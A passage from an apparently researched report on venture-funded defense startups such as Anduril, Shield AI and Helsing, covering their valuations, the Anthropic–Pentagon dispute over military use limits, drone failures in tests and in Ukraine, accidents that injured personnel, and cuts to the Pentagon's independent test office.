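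In May 2026, investors valued Anduril at $61 billion, about 30 times its 2025 revenue of a little over $2 billion. The established defense industry trades at 2 to 2.5 times revenue, according to Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens. At that rate, a traditional defense contractor would need between $24 billion and $31 billion in yearly revenue to be worth as much as Anduril. Anduril's revenue grew by 110% in 2025. At that pace, it could reach this level in about four years, but only if governments keep placing much larger orders.

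Stephens is more worried about smaller companies. He told Lazarus that nearly every mid-stage defense startup is valued at 50, 100 or even 200 times revenue, which he called "completely disconnected from reality". He said founders are too proud to sell for less than their last valuation, so most will keep running their companies until they fail. He expects only a couple of credible new contractors to emerge. Stephens would benefit if investors concluded that Anduril was one of the few safe investments, but Schimpf also sees "a bit of a bubble", and the gap between price and revenue is large regardless of Stephens's interests. Even Shield AI, which investors value at $12.7 billion, does not yet have a program of record, meaning a lasting line in the Pentagon's budget.

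A company that is running out of money has the strongest reason to sell a product before it is ready and the least money to test it. If the company fails after a sale, troops may be left with software that nobody updates. This matters more for AI than for a rifle, because AI needs updates as the enemy's jamming changes.

The Quincy Institute cites Rebellion Defense as a warning. Rebellion raised $150 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion within two years, with backing from Eric Schmidt. It staked its future on an AI tool for recognizing battlefield threats, failed to win Pentagon funding for it in 2023 and lost its chief executive. Investors bore the loss, as Anduril's founders say they should. The institute worries that if a similar company got into trouble while holding major contracts, the government might feel obliged to rescue it, or a richer competitor might buy it and leave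 the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

Successful companies create a different problem, because once a military has built its operations around one company's software, switching can become too expensive. In Schwarz's worst case, the supplier holds the government to ransom. In her milder one, it can keep selling the government "necessary" services forever. NSPM-11 now forbids companies to keep a way of disabling systems that troops depend on, but it does not make replacing those systems cheaper. Toh and Ayoub add that some of the challengers already depend on each other. Shield AI, for example, relies on Palantir for key components.

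A crash might not be all bad. Garfinkle argues that money raised on hype can still pay for innovations that last for decades. The Pentagon would benefit from those innovations only if it could keep using them after the companies that made them failed.

### Objections that apply to any seller

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if a prime contractor or a government arsenal built them. Human Rights Watch, the Future of Life Institute and the coalition Stop Killer Robots oppose letting machines choose human targets. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that such weapons would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants because they cannot interpret subtle signs of a person's intent. It would also be hard to hold an operator or developer responsible for a system whose behavior neither could predict.

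Better technology might weaken the first of these arguments, and a clear rule that the commander is responsible might weaken the second. Stop Killer Robots makes a moral objection that neither would weaken. It says these technologies "reduce living people to data points", which would be just as true of a weapon that never made a mistake. People who accept that view have no reason to care about failure rates, while Luckey, in his example of the land mine and the school bus, assumes that failure rates matter most.

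The Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo left in force Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch also wrote that the memo had apparently removed this requirement, which overstates the change.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues object more narrowly to using unreliable general-purpose AI models in targeting. Developers train these models, like the ones behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of varied data rather than for one military task. Toh and Ayoub explain that a language model searching messages for threats may take sarcasm literally or miss a threat in coded language. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyze intelligence and identify targets in the February 2026 strikes on Iran. In a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into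 instructions for machines.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not address Khlaaf's objection, because a person can still approve every attack in both cases. The risk is that the person approves a target the model got wrong.

### Workers and AI companies that object

Technology company employees have had limited success keeping their employers out of military work. Google gave up its Maven contract after employees protested in 2018, but Palantir and others continued the project. Google employees protested again in 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 the company dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to work with Anduril on defenses against drones. Anthropic made Claude available to the military through Palantir's systems.

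Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court record. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

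Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" terms, though it has said its technology will not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. That spring, Google and OpenAI both signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The dispute complicates the case against venture funding. Anthropic had raised billions from investors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, yet it kept a limit that it says cost it billions of dollars in business. The pressure to remove the limit came from the government. But the Pentagon could turn to a competitor almost immediately, so one company's restraint did little to restrict what the military could buy. Other companies have also seen how much business they could lose by refusing.

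Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon worries that a supplier's restrictions could make a system stop working during an operation. Courts have split over Hegseth's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because he acted under two different laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

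On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

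## Evidence from tests, combat and official oversight

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about whether AI is reliable enough for weapons. Tests and combat provide some evidence about the defense startups' products, but almost all the public evidence concerns weapons that break down, get jammed by an enemy or endanger their own side. Little of it concerns attacks on the wrong target, which opponents of autonomous weapons fear most.

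### Breakdowns in testing

In November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Anduril Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test soon afterward. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed both crashes and noted that the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the same day. But the purchase was part of a contract that covered testing and training, and officials had probably negotiated it before the crashes.

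Other Anduril products also broke down. In August 2025, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet before a planned test flight, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, a defense of the company, reports that a nail damaged the engine during a ground run. In mid-2026, a rocket motor exploded at Anduril's test site in Mississippi. The company called the explosion routine, but insiders said the schedule was slipping (Popa, 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*).

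Anduril replied to the 2025 reports in an essay that said "We do fail … a lot," according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said it runs thousands of tests a year and that journalists had picked out a handful of failures. It compared those failures to the explosions of SpaceX's Starship rocket, which look bad but teach engineers what to fix.

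Fury's later record supports this argument. The jet first flew two months after the engine damage, and Anduril won the Air Force's contract for drone wingmen in mid-2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*). By September the jet had flown alongside F-35 fighters, though Anduril was still working toward demonstrating crewed and uncrewed jets operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

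The argument is weaker for Altius than for Fury, which was a prototype. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and had been sending it to Ukraine since 2023. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights had gone, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

Shield AI's V-BAT has crashed more often, according to Jeans's June 2026 Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*. Two people familiar with the matter said that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. In February 2026, Shield AI paused flights for several weeks to find out what caused a series of crashes.

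Shield AI did not comment on the losses in its own fleet. It said that customers had reported only 10 mishaps since early 2025 and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Both figures could be right, since a company may fly its test aircraft harder than customers fly theirs. But a quarter of the fleet is a lot to lose for a million-dollar aircraft already in service with several militaries.

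### What happened under jamming in Ukraine

Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost surveillance drones early in the war. Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted their flights and frustrated the soldiers using them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misjudged both the terrain and the jamming. Anduril said that everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that an updated model, the Ghost X, had fixed the problems by December 2023.

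Altius had similar trouble. Anduril sent Ukraine about 100 of the drones in 2023, but they often lost communications and missed their targets, and the country's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 (RazomUA, *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*). Anduril acknowledged in its essay that both Altius and Ghost struggled early on, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent.

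Even so, Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That month Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more of them, and it later said that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the drones. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the navy received newer drones than the SBU had used, and it planned to use them over the Black Sea. Ukraine's armed forces would not comment because weapons' effectiveness is a state secret there.

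Shield AI's V-BAT drone is the clearest case of a startup fixing a product after it failed in the war. The first ones sent to Ukraine could not cope with jamming and lacked the company's Hivemind software, which engineers took about eight months to add. In the summer of 2024, Ukrainians tried to bring down the improved drone with seven jammers over two days. In a second trial, a V-BAT flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian air-defense system, which Ukrainian forces then hit with a rocket.

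In *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, Mathews (2025) reviewed Ukrainian documents that recorded both trials as successes. Shield AI is the only source for the claim that its drones flew more than 35 missions and identified more than 200 targets in 2025.

The V-BAT's improvement shows why militaries want autonomy. An aircraft that depends on a radio link and satellite navigation is of little use where an enemy can block both. The software helped the V-BAT fly and find targets, but people still decided what to attack. Autonomy in the last seconds of a strike is riskier. If jamming cuts the link and a drone such as Helsing's HX-2 finishes the attack by itself, the operator who selected the target can no longer call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

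Ukraine is also a demanding test for drones, but most Western models have seen little use there. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that 96% of the million drones sent to the front that year were made in Ukraine. The startups' successes in the war show that their products can work, but those successes are a small part of the evidence on drone warfare.

### Helsing and the German debate

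Helsing first supplied Ukraine with the HF-1, a strike drone it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, and then with its own HX-2. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that people familiar with the HF-1 had complained about its price and software. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on further HX-2 orders after many of the drones failed to take off in frontline trials. Helsing disputed that account. The reported technical problems were all breakdowns or failures under jamming, and none involved a drone choosing a wrong target.

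The reports came as Germany was deciding whether to buy strike drones from Helsing and from Stark, a younger German startup. Stark's drone had missed its targets in all four attempts during British and German army trials, according to the Financial Times. Supporters wanted a German brigade in Lithuania to have strike drones soon to deter Russia. Critics asked why Germany should commit so much money to products with mixed results. Some also objected that Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir, held a stake in Stark.

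In February 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders worth more than €500 million from the two companies but limited what the government could spend on later ones. This compromise would give soldiers drones to train with and let parliament refuse to pay for more if the drones did not improve.

### Better results in Taiwan

Taiwan received its first Altius drones in August 2025. Only two of five drones reportedly succeeded in early live-fire tests, though the army said the drones were performing normally (O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026, *Weekly Arms Update*).

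A drill on June 3, 2026, went much better. Taiwanese forces fired more than a dozen Altius-600M attack drones at targets at sea, and all of them hit, according to FTV News (2026). Army Recognition attributes that result to Taiwan's military news agency. Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊* (2026) that over 90% of that day's drone firings went smoothly, but that some munitions missed or did not explode. Its figure also covers other types of drone fired at a second site, so the misses may not have involved Altius.

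The June result is good evidence that Altius can hit a target in a planned drill, but much weaker evidence that the drone would work against the Chinese jamming Taiwan would face in an invasion.

### Accidents that endangered friendly forces and bystanders

In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise off California. More than a dozen of them, running Anduril's Lattice software, rejected their instructions and shut down to idle. The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, although stopping is a sensible default when a machine malfunctions. Crews worked until 9 the next morning to tow them in. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the incident. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage in which four sailors accused Anduril of safety violations and of misguiding the military. They warned that troops would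 be in extreme danger, and that people could die, unless someone corrected and checked the software immediately.

The Navy said it handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. The sailors' warning still deserves weight because they were there and had no evident financial interest in the outcome. It is also the closest thing in the public record to direct evidence that a venture-backed company's autonomy software put troops in danger.

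Several other Anduril failures could have hurt someone. In January 2025, a Ghost X drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it has since fixed. Before one Altius trial, engineers found that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. They paused the demonstration, and the drone flew two days later. In August 2025, a crash during a test of Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

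In April 2024, a Shield AI V-BAT drone tipped over during a test with the U.S. Navy, and a service member who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Forbes first reported the injury in May 2025. It quoted Brandon Tseng as saying that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures," according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*.

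The Navy's investigation, parts of which Mathews obtained, confirms the injury but weakens Tseng's defense. It found that Shield AI's preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. The company later added a warning near the propeller, hands-on training, and a way to launch and land without anyone standing nearby.

On May 12, 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian navy official and broke a third during training on a boat off Texas. Shield AI blamed a violation of safety procedures, but Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Jeans also reported a near miss in July 2025, when a V-BAT failed to detect a small plane during a test of the drone's collision-avoidance system. The plane, carrying two employees and one employee's young son, had to turn away.

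Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges that the company altered crash reports to make its V-BAT drone look better and told the Greek military that a drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Miller says Shield AI fired him for raising safety concerns. The company says his claims lack merit, and no court has ruled on them. If his claims are true, they would matter more than any single crash, because buyers often rely on a company's own data to judge whether its drone is ready.

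The 2024 accident also complicates the argument that pressure from investors to grow makes companies careless. The accident grounded the V-BAT for two weeks and delayed several contracts, and Shield AI blamed it for missing a $400 million revenue target by $100 million. Companies that want to grow therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents, at least when customers find out about them.

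### No public case of a wrong target

No public report has shown a weapon from Anduril, Shield AI or Helsing choosing and attacking a wrong target by itself, but this is only partly reassuring. The companies say people select the targets, so their weapons may have had few chances to make this mistake. Palantir's Maven only suggests targets, so an error there could look like an officer's bad decision. And when the performance of weapons in a war is secret, investigators may never learn why a drone hit a particular building.

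In the best-known case of an automated weapon attacking the wrong target, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot was made by the prime contractor now called RTX. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Patriot had gone through decades of slow, conventional development and testing, but neither that nor the presence of an operator prevented the mistakes.

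### Comparison with established contractors

Established companies have had accidents with similar new technology. General Atomics, which has built military drones since the 1990s, lost a YFQ-42, its rival to Fury, in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the crash to a newly designed autopilot. In June 2025, a Navy drone boat capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. A source told DefenseScoop that the captain appeared to be in danger, though the Navy said he declined medical attention.

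That drone boat used autonomy software from L3Harris, a large, publicly traded contractor. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, an operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris defended its software and said the operator was not its employee.

Pressure to show results also exists outside startups. ProPublica reported that the Navy sent the USS Freedom, a warship from a Lockheed Martin program, to a major exercise because senior officers did not want to keep it in port, even though one of its four engines was not working.

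These cases show that a weapon can be rushed or faulty without venture capital. They cannot show whether startups fail more often, because neither startups nor older companies publish enough data to calculate failures per flight hour or per test for comparable products. Journalists have also covered Anduril and Shield AI much more than most contractors, which makes the two companies' failures more visible.

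### Cuts to the operational test office

An independent test office could make such comparisons and find faults before troops depend on a weapon. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

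In other accounts, the office had 94 staff before the cut. That figure appears to cover the people working there, including military officers, whereas the figure of 126 covers civilian posts, including vacant ones. This does not fully explain the gap, since GAO found that more than 94 civilian posts were filled, but the cut was severe by either count.

Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that kept the Pentagon from getting the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. Some former officials doubted that safety would suffer. The Pentagon's test oversight office doesn't run the tests itself, and each military service still has its own testers. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, which is why Congress created this independent office in 1983.

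The office now oversees fewer programs. In May 2025 it had 173 on its oversight list, and it then removed 90. Some removals were harmless, such as when a program was canceled or merged with another. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer needed.

The gap is widest for weapons that the Pentagon buys quickly. GAO found that only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on one fast track, the middle tier of acquisition, were on the oversight list. The law does not clearly require the office to oversee these programs, and GAO asks in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) whether Congress should add such a requirement.

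The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They also said that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. GAO found gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Losing experts in this field is particularly bad because jamming defeated Ghost, Altius and the first V-BATs in Ukraine.

Even so, GAO's findings do not identify a faulty weapon that slipped through, only a greater risk that one could. Part of the evidence comes from employees who have an interest in keeping their office large, although they also know its work best. The cuts affect bombers, ships and missiles as well as drones, and much of the testing is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many startup products lost oversight. The failures in Ukraine and the first V-BAT injury happened before May 2025, so the cuts cannot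 explain them.

The Pentagon has shown little sign of wanting to slow down. Shield AI is developing the X-BAT, a much larger drone that will reportedly use the same flight controls as the V-BAT. A Pentagon spokesperson, asked whether this was a concern, told Jeans that the department had a mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale." If the Senate's draft defense bill becomes law, the operational test office will have to check autonomous weapons with about a quarter of the civilian posts it had before the cuts.
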